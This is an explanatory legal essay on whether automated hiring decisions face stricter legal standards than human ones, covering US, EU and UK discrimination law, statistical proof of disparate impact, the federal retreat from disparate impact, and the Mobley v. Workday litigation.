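# Do automated hiring decisions face a stricter legal standard than human ones, and what does that mean for disability accommodation?

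## What counts as an automated hiring decision, and which laws govern hiring?

A hiring decision is automated when software makes or materially shapes the decision to reject, rank or advance a job applicant. The software can range from a fixed rule attached to an application form to a machine-learning model that scores a recorded interview. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer that uses such software is subject to the same anti-discrimination statutes as one that hires without it, and may also have duties that apply only when software is involved. Whether this amounts to a stricter standard depends on what "strict" means. The question matters particularly for disabled applicants, who may need an employer to change the hiring process before any person has looked at their application.

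Estimates of how many employers use these tools vary widely. SHRM, an American professional body for human-resources staff, reported in March 2026 that 27% of organisations use AI for recruitment. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose, which puts a rough ceiling on its use in hiring there. Neither figure is likely to include older rule-based filters, which can reject people without AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) repeats a much higher figure, over 90% of US employers, from a World Economic Forum article. That figure may rest on a looser definition. The paper's own data give a better idea of the scale. In that dataset, 3.4 million people sent 4 million applications to 156 employers, and one vendor's algorithms assessed every application.

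### From application form to offer

Employers that receive many applications narrow them down in stages, a process recruiters call a funnel. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes where software is used in the funnel, drawing on evidence from more than 30 employers. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of an annual recruitment drive that brings in around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. About 99 in 100 of those applicants must be rejected at some stage.

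The applicant starts by filling in a form, uploading a résumé or answering a chatbot's questions. A program called a parser then sorts the text into fields such as job titles, qualifications and dates. Parsing alone doesn't advance or reject the applicant, but a parser that misreads a date can create a false gap in employment, and later stages may work from the parsed record.

A knockout question, or "kill question", asks for a yes or no answer to something like whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. If she gives the wrong answer, software rejects her with no person involved. The ICO still does not regard this as a "decision" under the UK's rules on automated decision-making, because in its view the system only enforces a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. Anti-discrimination law has no such exception and treats the rejection as a refusal to hire.

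The software then scores or ranks the remaining applicants by looking for the words, skills or qualifications the employer wants. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026), a review of research and regulation on hiring software, cites speeds of about one résumé per second. At that rate, the 10,000 applications would take just under three hours.

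The effect of a score depends on the employer's settings. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a system with a threshold, in which high scorers may go through to interview and applicants below the threshold may be rejected before a recruiter can look at their applications. Without a threshold, the score only sets the order in which a recruiter reads applications, though an applicant ranked 9,000th out of 10,000 is not much better off than one who was rejected. The same algorithm can also give identical résumés different scores on different attempts, as the campaign group Privacy International found when it tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources* in 2026.

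Some employers add a game, a psychometric test or a recorded video interview, especially for graduate jobs where applicants have little to put on a résumé. The software scores how the applicant plays, or evaluates the language, tone and content of her speech to predict her personality type. The ICO found no employer using AI to detect emotions in these videos. The output is again a score, which the employer can use as a cut-off or give to a manager to read.

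Employers in the ICO's sample tended to automate the early stages of hiring, before any direct human contact, so a person is usually in charge by the live interview. Software may still score a transcript of the interview, but the interviewer can use or ignore the score. A person normally decides whether to make an offer.

Hiring software is often several products. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe funnels in which one vendor supplies the parser, another supplies the ranking model, and the employer sets the threshold. The employer is then the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and it may be unable to inspect the products it bought.

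### When advice becomes a decision

Rejecting, ranking and advising overlap in practice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that grades each candidate red, amber or green and also shows the hiring manager the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

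The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. European data-protection law uses that term for decisions with no meaningful human involvement. If the manager reads and weighs a green candidate's answers, the decision is a human one. The same tool can therefore make some decisions and only support others. All of them are automated hiring decisions in the broader sense, because the colour affected what happened to every candidate.

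Employers' own descriptions are a poor guide to whether their hiring decisions are solely automated. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the same report, the regulator contacted 37 employers it had identified as likely users of these tools. Most thought it unlikely that the rules on solely automated decisions applied to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably making such decisions. Because the ICO selected likely users, this figure is not an adoption rate, and the evidence came from voluntary conversations, not a formal audit. Still, it suggests that many employers sincerely believe a person is making decisions that are actually automated.

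### The same rule in software and in a recruiter's head

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's software rejects every applicant with more than six months out of work. One applicant has a 14-month gap because she was having treatment for cancer. The software calculates the gap from two dates and rejects her. She also applies to a second firm, where a recruiter reads the résumés himself, follows the same rule of thumb, and rejects her too.

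The rule and the result are identical, but the two employers apply the rule differently. The retailer's filter applies it every time and ignores cover letters. The recruiter might make an exception because he notices a line about chemotherapy or is short of candidates that week, or he might forget the rule. He might also enforce it against people he dislikes and waive it for people he likes.

An employment gap can act as a proxy, a data point that stands in for a protected trait. The rule can disadvantage people who have been seriously ill even if the software has no record of the cancer and the recruiter doesn't know about it. It may also disadvantage parents who stopped work to raise children, and older workers. In the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, the US Congress found that long-term unemployment was high among older workers relative to younger ones.

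The retailer's filter is hard to classify. If the retailer sets it up as a knockout question, the ICO's reasoning about static rules suggests there is no "decision" under UK data-protection law. But the ICO's examples are the right to work and skills or qualifications the job requires, and an unbroken work history is neither. If a gap in work history instead lowers an applicant's score, the case for calling the outcome a decision is much stronger.

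### The law that applies to both

Disparate treatment, which UK and EU lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. If the recruiter reads the word "chemotherapy" and rejects the applicant because she has had cancer, that is disparate treatment. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The gap rule could be an example, since it mentions no protected trait.

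Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, observes that scholars of law and technology have mostly worried about the improper use of protected variables, which is a disparate-treatment concern, while employment lawyers now concentrate on effects on protected groups. This difference matters for software because an employer that deletes the "disability" field from its model stops using the variable but leaves the gap rule unchanged.

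A reasonable accommodation is a change to a job or hiring process that a disabled person needs and that does not unduly burden the employer. The UK term is "reasonable adjustment". While a ban on disparate treatment mostly requires an employer to ignore a trait, accommodation requires the employer to notice one person's disability and respond to it, perhaps by disregarding the 14 months.

US federal law spreads these ideas over three main statutes, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces against private employers:

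- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and applies to employers with 15 or more employees.
- The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, though an employer may defend itself by pointing to "reasonable factors other than age".
- The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers disability. Its central ban, in the US Code's *Discrimination* section, extends expressly to job application procedures, and it treats both a failure to accommodate a known limitation and the use of unjustified criteria that screen out disabled people as discrimination.

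The ADA also bars an employer from asking, before it makes an offer, whether an applicant has a disability. The retailer may therefore not know what the 14 months were unless the applicant volunteers it.

The EU works through directives, which require each member state to pass national laws that meet a common minimum standard. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin. The Employment Equality Directive of the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and contains the accommodation duty. A 2006 directive covers sex. An applicant in Paris or Warsaw would normally sue under the French or Polish laws that implement these directives.

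The UK's rules are in one statute, the *Equality Act 2010*. It bars direct and indirect discrimination based on protected characteristics, which include age, disability and sexual orientation (Legal Action Group, *Introduction and statutory machinery*). Where an employer's "provision, criterion or practice" puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage, the employer must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. Cancer counts as a disability under the Act from diagnosis, so the applicant in the example would not have to argue that it is one.

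Data-protection law governs what an organisation does with information about people, whether or not anyone suffers discrimination. An employer needs a lawful basis for using an applicant's data and has to tell the applicant how it uses them. The main laws are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 22 of the EU regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have significant effects. The UK relaxed this limit in February 2026, but the EU has not, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. The United States has no general federal counterpart, though some states and cities, including California, Colorado and New York City, have their own rules for automated decision systems. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk.

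### Three senses of "stricter"

People who say that the law holds software to a stricter standard can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean a harder test for liability, so that some conduct that is lawful when a person does it would be unlawful when software does it. On the same facts, the retailer would lose its case and the recruiter's firm would win, only because the retailer used software to apply the rule.

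They may instead mean that the same test applies to both employers, but the applicant can prove her case more easily against one of them. The retailer's rule is recorded as a setting or a line of code, while the recruiter keeps his in his head and may honestly deny having it. Software doesn't always make proof easier, though. The applicant may never learn that there was a six-month rule, and if the gap is one of hundreds of inputs to a model, even the retailer might struggle to work out how much the gap affected the result.

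Or they may mean extra procedural duties, such as telling applicants about the software, testing it for bias or offering a review by a person. An employer can breach these duties without discriminating against anyone, as the retailer would if it forgot to send a notice about a fair filter. The retailer could also send every notice on time while its filter unlawfully shut out disabled people. A notice may still help the applicant with the 14-month gap a lot, because she can hardly ask for an exception to a filter she has never heard of.

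Ajunwa reports that legal scholars who raise the subject of biased software often hear the objection "What's new?", since human recruiters have biases too. Separating the test for liability from proof and procedural duties helps answer it. The objection deserves a serious answer when applied to the test for liability, because a bad rule may be equally bad whoever applies it. It is weaker when applied to proof, because it matters a great deal whether a rule is stored in a settings file or in someone's memory. It has little bearing on the procedural duties, which legislators wrote with software in mind.

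## Does anti-discrimination law judge software and managers by different tests?

US law applies the same liability test to the retailer's six-month filter as to a recruiter who follows the same rule from habit. The Supreme Court devised the disparate impact test in 1971 for fixed requirements that an employer imposed on everyone, and extended it to managers' personal judgment only in 1988. In practice, lawyers tend to challenge managers' decisions as disparate treatment and software decisions as disparate impact, so a government that abandons disparate impact reduces the legal risk more for software decisions than for managers' decisions. The US federal government has been abandoning it since April 2025.

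### From a diploma rule to a supervisor's judgment

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used to confine its Black employees to the labouring department, where pay was lowest. It required a high-school diploma for the better jobs, and on the day Title VII took effect it added written aptitude tests. Statewide, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The trial court found that the company did not intend to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. White employees who had started before the diploma rule were doing the work well without a diploma.

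Duke Power's diploma rule worked much like a knockout question, leaving no room for opinions of the applicant. *Griggs* did not decide whether an employer with no rule could also be liable for disparate impact.

Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and left the choice to its supervisors. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that she could bring a disparate impact claim against this kind of discretion. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that an employer could otherwise escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to a discriminatory test and calling the whole process subjective.

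In a part of her opinion that only three other justices joined, O'Connor predicted that employers would find discretionary judgments easier to justify than standardised tests, since tests cannot accurately measure qualities such as tact or common sense. On that view, the same legal standard applies to both, but an employer needs less evidence to defend a manager's judgment than a test.

A year later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Court made disparate impact claims harder to win, partly by leaving workers with the burden of disproving an employer's business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved that burden to employers and wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII for the first time.

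### The test, step by step

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, explains how a claim proceeds under the 1991 Act. Suppose a woman who spent two years at home with a child applies to the retailer, its filter rejects her, and she sues for sex discrimination.

She must identify a "particular employment practice", which is easy here because the retailer has a single rule about gaps. If a model with hundreds of inputs had rejected her instead, she could rely on another provision of the Act. It allows the court to treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if she shows that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". Congress wrote that provision long before employers used machine learning, and it applies equally to a supervisor who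 cannot say how he weighed a candidate's experience against her manner.

She must also show that the practice causes a disparate impact on women. The Act gives no figure for how large the disparity must be, so courts rely on statistics.

The retailer then has to prove that the rule is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might offer evidence that shop staff who return after a long gap perform worse or leave sooner. This step is harder to assess for a machine-learning model, because its designers may know that an input predicts good performance without knowing why. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that courts would probably accept an accurate model as job related. Pauline Kim, in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), thought that a correlation should not be enough, and that the employer should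 have to show that its model is free of biased data and similar errors. A recruiter's hunch raises a similar problem, because he may also believe in a pattern he cannot explain.

If the retailer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice that would serve its needs with less effect on women. She might propose a two-year limit, or a filter that ignores gaps for childcare.

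This text does not distinguish between machines and people. Title VII does have two provisions on tests. One permits professionally developed ability tests as long as the employer does not design or use them to discriminate. The other forbids employers to adjust test scores, or set different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A scoring tool is more likely to count as a test than an unstructured interview with a manager, so the ban on adjusting scores probably matters more to employers that use software, though it would apply equally to a paper exam marked by hand.

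### What the four-fifths rule measures

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their rule of thumb, a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule has no equivalent for age or disability.

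Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women pass the retailer's filter. The women's pass rate (42%) is 70% of the men's (60%), so the filter falls short of the 80% the rule requires. At least 480 women would have had to pass for the filter to meet the rule.

The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants, so courts also look at statistical significance. The last column of this table gives the gap between the two pass rates in standard deviations. Courts usually treat a gap of more than about two standard deviations as a sign that chance doesn't explain it.

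| Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio | Meets four-fifths rule? | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 | No | 8.1 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | No | 0.9 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.83 | Yes | 4.5 |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | Yes | 7.5 |

With ten applicants in each group, a ratio of 0.67 could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the filter easily meets the rule although it rejects women five times as often as men. This is a weakness when an employer uses several mild filters in sequence. Three stages with a ratio of 0.85 would each meet the rule, but their combined ratio would be about 0.61.

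So the retailer's ratio of 0.70, with 1,000 applicants in each group, is good evidence of a real disparity. It does not show what caused the disparity, since fewer of the women might have had some qualification that the filter also checked. The ratio alone does not make the filter unlawful, because the retailer may still be able to justify it. It also does not show whether software or a person did the sorting, since a manager who read all 2,000 résumés and passed the same numbers would have the same ratio.

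### Can software discriminate on purpose?

The defendant in a disparate treatment case is normally the employer, so although software has no intentions, a court still has to decide why the employer rejected the applicant. The answer depends on how the protected trait came to affect the decision.

The law most clearly applies the same test to software and managers when an employer uses the protected trait itself to make the decision. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. A recruiter who rejected the same applications by hand would have exposed the company to the same claim.

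In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court held the policy unlawful. By the same logic, an employer cannot defend a model that lowers women's scores by showing that sex improved its predictions. The law is less clear if the model receives the applicant's sex but gives it no weight, since a rejected woman would then struggle to show that she lost the job because of her sex.

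An employer can also choose a proxy deliberately. The retailer's six-month rule is disparate treatment if the retailer adopted it to keep out mothers, but not if it did so because it thought that skills fade. This is true whether the rule is in its software or in a memo to recruiters. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that years of service and age are distinct, even though they tend to rise together, but left open liability for an employer that uses years of service as a proxy for age.

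The hard case is a proxy that the software learned by itself. Ajunwa describes how Amazon's engineers built 500 models that searched past candidates' résumés for about 50,000 terms. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women-only colleges, possibly because most of the résumés it had learned from were men's. Amazon disbanded it. Nobody appears to have wanted this result, so a US lawyer would normally treat it as disparate impact. But if a manager had written a rule deducting points for women's colleges, few people would call it neutral.

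If the employer finds the pattern and keeps using the tool, that knowledge alone may not be enough to prove intent, though a jury could take it as evidence. Under *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case that courts also cite in employment disputes, a decision-maker intends a harmful effect only if it acts because of the effect, and not merely in spite of it. Ajunwa proposes a stricter doctrine of "discrimination per se", in which an employer's failure to audit its hiring software and correct any disparate impact would be prima facie evidence of intent, enough to establish intent unless the employer rebuts it. This proposal, which is not current law, would set a harder test for software than for people, because employers have no matching duty to audit their managers' instincts.

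The classification also affects what a successful applicant can recover. Under the 1991 Act, she can seek compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, capped according to the employer's size. For disparate impact, she can get back pay or a court order, but not those damages. A learned proxy may therefore cost an employer less than a prejudiced manager would, even if both reject the same women.

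### Direct discrimination in the EU and the UK

The classification matters even more in the EU and the UK, where an employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The employer generally cannot justify direct discrimination unless it is based on age or falls under a narrow exception, such as a genuine occupational requirement.

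Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. Although the council wanted to help pensioners, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it had discriminated directly against him, because the pension age was based on sex.

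Most legal writers have assumed that biased algorithms discriminate indirectly. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some discriminate directly, because they use a criterion so closely tied to a protected trait that using it amounts to using the trait, as in *James*. If this is right, an employer using such an algorithm loses the defence of justification, however well the tool predicts performance.

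Amazon's tool fits this argument well. Only women attend a women's college, so a penalty for attending one falls only on women. The argument can hold even though most women went elsewhere and escaped the penalty. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although most women are not pregnant at any given time.

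The argument is much weaker for the retailer's filter, which also catches people who went travelling or were unlucky in a recession. The filter is an ordinary case of indirect discrimination. Many inputs to a hiring model are loose proxies of this sort. It is harder to say what a court should do when several hundred such proxies together identify women almost perfectly, though none does so alone. The argument suggests that this is direct discrimination, but a judge used to looking at one criterion at a time might well disagree.

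The best reason to take the argument seriously is a comparison with managers. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that an interviewer can discriminate directly even if race influenced his decision unconsciously. A manager who has absorbed a preference for men from years of working with them could therefore be liable with no chance to justify himself. If a model learned the same preference from the same firm's records and this counted only as indirect discrimination, the firm could try to justify it, so software would face an easier test than managers do.

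The European test for indirect discrimination also differs from the American one. EU and UK law have no four-fifths rule. A claimant has to show that the employer's criterion puts her group at a "particular disadvantage", but not why it does. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority and older civil servants failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew the reason. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to establish it, which should help applicants who face an opaque model. An American applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas a European employer may have to explain why it did not use one, as part of showing that its criterion was proportionate. These rules are the same whether a person or a program applies the criterion.

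### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability in all contexts "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. About a month later the EEOC dropped its pending disparate impact cases, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026), by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. That September the agency told its field offices to close every disparate impact investigation by the end of the month. It sent people whose complaints rested only on that theory letters permitting them to sue on their own. One of them sued the EEOC instead, as the law firm Seyfarth reports in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists,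 whom it would need to build a case against a hiring algorithm.

In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that disparate impact liability, as the EEOC had applied it, is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment.

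The worry is justified for employers that use software. A retailer that finds a ratio of 0.70 and then rescores applicants by sex would break the law in a different way. But *Ricci* also allows an employer to consider how to make a test fair to everyone before using it, so the retailer could drop the gap rule before the next round of hiring.

The Office proposes to keep the statutory test but make it much easier for employers to pass. It would presume that selection procedures are job related, and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. The retailer could defend its six-month rule by saying that recent experience is useful, without a study to prove it. Most hiring models would pass too, because a vendor can nearly always offer a plausible link between its model's inputs and the job.

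This is a strained reading of the law. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held Duke Power liable even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination there. That may be true, but it was not the reason the Court gave. The Office also wants applicants to prove that an alternative would be "equally effective", but it had to add those words in square brackets when quoting the 1991 Act. It takes the phrase from *Wards Cove*, although the Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. Similar language appears in *Watson*, but in the part that lacked a majority. Still, the Supreme Court narrowed a comparable test for voting rights in *Louisiana v. Callais* in 2026, so the Office's reading could prevail.

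The EEOC has since been removing its own rules. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). In the same month the White House received the EEOC's plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. On 9 December, SHRM reported that the EEOC had approved a final rule withdrawing them (*EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). Such rules normally take effect on a date published in the Federal Register, so the approval may not have ended the Guidelines immediately.

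The EEOC also voted 2-1 in December to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers, which it had done for six decades (Hsu, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). When the proposal first came up in July, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that the data reveal patterns that don't show up in individual complaints (Seyfarth, *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports*, 2026). The loss is probably modest for hiring software, because the reports counted employees but not rejected applicants, so they could not show the pass rate of any particular filter.

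### Why the statute survives, and who benefits from the retreat

An executive order cannot repeal an Act of Congress, and the disparate impact test has been in Title VII since 1991. The law firm Epstein Becker Green thinks the Office's opinion binds only the EEOC, while an article in the National Law Review says it binds all federal agencies. Either way, it does not bind the courts. Rejected applicants can still bring disparate impact claims after filing a charge with the EEOC, and a court can still calculate a ratio of 0.70 without a federal guideline. Many states also have their own versions of the test. Epstein Becker Green reports that New York and New Jersey expanded theirs in December 2025, and that California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised such claims.

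Even so, the retreat favours software. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account. Seyfarth, a firm that advises employers, expects the EEOC to have more difficulty challenging neutral algorithms and to concentrate on hiring practices that show signs of intent. A manager who tells a colleague that he doesn't want any more mothers on the team shows such a sign, but a filter that rejects the same women usually doesn't. A woman rejected by the filter is therefore less likely to get help from a federal investigator, and has to pay for a lawyer and a statistician herself.

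Private lawyers may fill some of this gap, because one filter can reject thousands of people who could then sue together. *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case against a maker of hiring software, relies mainly on disparate impact. Its claims include age discrimination against older applicants, which the Office expressly left out of its opinion. But two federal appeals courts have held that the age statute allows employees, not job applicants, to bring disparate impact claims.

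This dispute matters less to disabled applicants. The Office's opinion is about Title VII, while the ADA has its own ban on criteria that screen out disabled people. The ADA can protect a single applicant who has no statistics about anyone else.

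## Is discrimination by software easier to prove than discrimination by a person?

Discrimination by software is usually easier to prove than discrimination by a manager if the applicant can get the records, because one rule produced thousands of decisions and an expert can run them again. But the records are hard to get. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and the employer and the vendor may each hold part of the evidence and tell her to ask the other. European courts can count an employer's secrecy against it, but an American applicant mostly has to get the records through litigation.

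### Running the decision again

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, mainly because it is so hard to find out from a manager why he rejected someone. He may lie, and even an honest manager may not know. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but then insisted that the others had made no difference. A manager who says he picked a "good worker" may also be unable to say what he meant, or whether he would have picked her if she had been a man.

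An expert can test hiring software by changing one fact in an application and running it again, without reading the code. In the retailer's case, she would replace the 14-month gap with continuous employment and see whether the application passes. Occasionally an applicant can do this alone. The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, the tutoring company that allegedly rejected older applicants automatically, began with a woman who applied twice with different dates of birth. The company offered her an interview only when she appeared younger.

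Rerunning applications can also show what caused a disparity, which pass rates alone cannot. To test the retailer's filter, which passed 60% of men and 42% of women, the expert can switch off the gap rule and rerun all 2,000 applications. If 650 men and 630 women then pass, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's rises from 0.70 to 0.97, so the gap rule caused almost all of the disparity. She can also test whether a two-year limit would be a less discriminatory alternative. A recruiter's decisions can't be tested this way, because he can't forget his rule of thumb and reread the same résumés without it.

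For a machine-learning model, Kleinberg and colleagues also want to examine how people built it. The records should show what outcome the designers chose to predict, what information they gave the model and whose career data they used to train it. If they trained it to predict managers' ratings instead of sales, for example, it may have reproduced the managers' prejudices.

Swapping "female" for "male" has no effect on a model with no field for sex, even if the model penalises a proxy for sex such as part-time work. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes resetting an applicant's protected traits and their known proxies to the values of the advantaged group and comparing the two scores. This requires running the model twice per applicant, but not access to its internals. Barach reports that reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people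 harmed. However, he defined harm by the same kind of rescoring, so the result doesn't show that the method finds what a court would call discrimination. He also used census and criminal-justice data, not hiring records. The method misses any proxy that the expert listing them leaves out.

All these tests are possible only if someone has kept the model and the applications. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require this record-keeping, and warn that without such safeguards algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect.

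### One filter and fifty managers

Software also makes far more decisions under one rule than any manager does. Suppose 50% of men and 40% of women pass a screening stage. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce. With *n* men and *n* women, and an overall pass rate of 45%, the standard error is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 × 2/*n*. This gives the gap in standard deviations, called a z-score, and courts usually look for a z-score of about two.

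| Applicants in each group | Men who pass | Women who pass | Standard error (percentage points) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 15.7 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

If a manager considers 20 men and 20 women, chance alone might produce a gap in selection rates at least as large as his more than half the time, so his figures don't prove bias even if he is biased. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 140,000 times.

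If 50 managers each saw 20 men and 20 women and passed them at these rates, their combined record would match the filter's, with a z-score of 4.5. But combining their decisions can mislead. Suppose one store passes 80% of all its applicants and another passes 20%. If half of the men but only a third of the women apply to the first store, 50% of men and 40% of women will pass overall, although neither store treats women worse. A statistician can correct for this by comparing men and women within each store before combining the results, and would have to do the same for each employer if many employers used one program with different thresholds.

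The law can also prevent applicants from combining different managers' decisions in one lawsuit. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotions. Wal-Mart left most of these decisions to local managers in about 3,400 stores. To sue as a class, the women needed a common question whose answer would resolve a central issue in all their claims. The Court found none, because proving that one manager had misused his discretion would not prove that another had. The women's expert testified that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to sex bias, but he couldn't say whether stereotypes had determined 0.5% of its decisions or 95%.

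Four justices disagreed on this point. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that giving managers discretion could itself be the common cause, since managers in the same corporate culture may share the same biases. *Watson* used similar reasoning, and it still allows an individual to challenge such a practice. After *Dukes*, though, a large group can rarely do so together.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes*, the Court left employees two options. They can show that the employer had a general policy of discrimination or that it used a biased testing procedure. A program that scores every applicant looks much more like a test than a manager's hunch does.

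### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and he says all of them rejected him. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he inferred that the rejections were automated because many were immediate or came in the middle of the night. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

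Mobley sued the vendor and not the employers, so the court first had to decide whether anti-discrimination law applied to Workday. It dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. That July, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Federal anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to its software. By contrast, Judge Rita Lin said, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age. Epstein Becker Green reports that she thought an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law.

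The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate, but she allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. An employer remains responsible for hiring it has delegated, even if the vendor is also liable. For an applicant trying to prove a case, the main benefit of suing the vendor is that one lawsuit can cover rejections by many employers.

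Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform since September 2020. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claims if Workday's AI had scored or screened them but not recommended them. Workday objected that employers could switch off the AI features and that they differed in how much weight they gave its scores. Judge Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question for the whole group, and quoted the passage in *Dukes* on biased tests.

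Part of the contrast with *Dukes* is procedural. The women in *Dukes* had to meet the strict rules for class actions. Under the age statute, each person must opt in, and the judge initially asks little more than whether a common policy is plausible. Workday can ask Judge Lin to break up the group once the parties have exchanged evidence. If its customers' settings explain most of the disparity, the case would look more like *Dukes*, where individual store managers made the decisions. Mobley's race and disability claims would have to meet the stricter class-action rules, and in January 2026 Judge Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle such a class, saying they had apparently been "asleep at the wheel" (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

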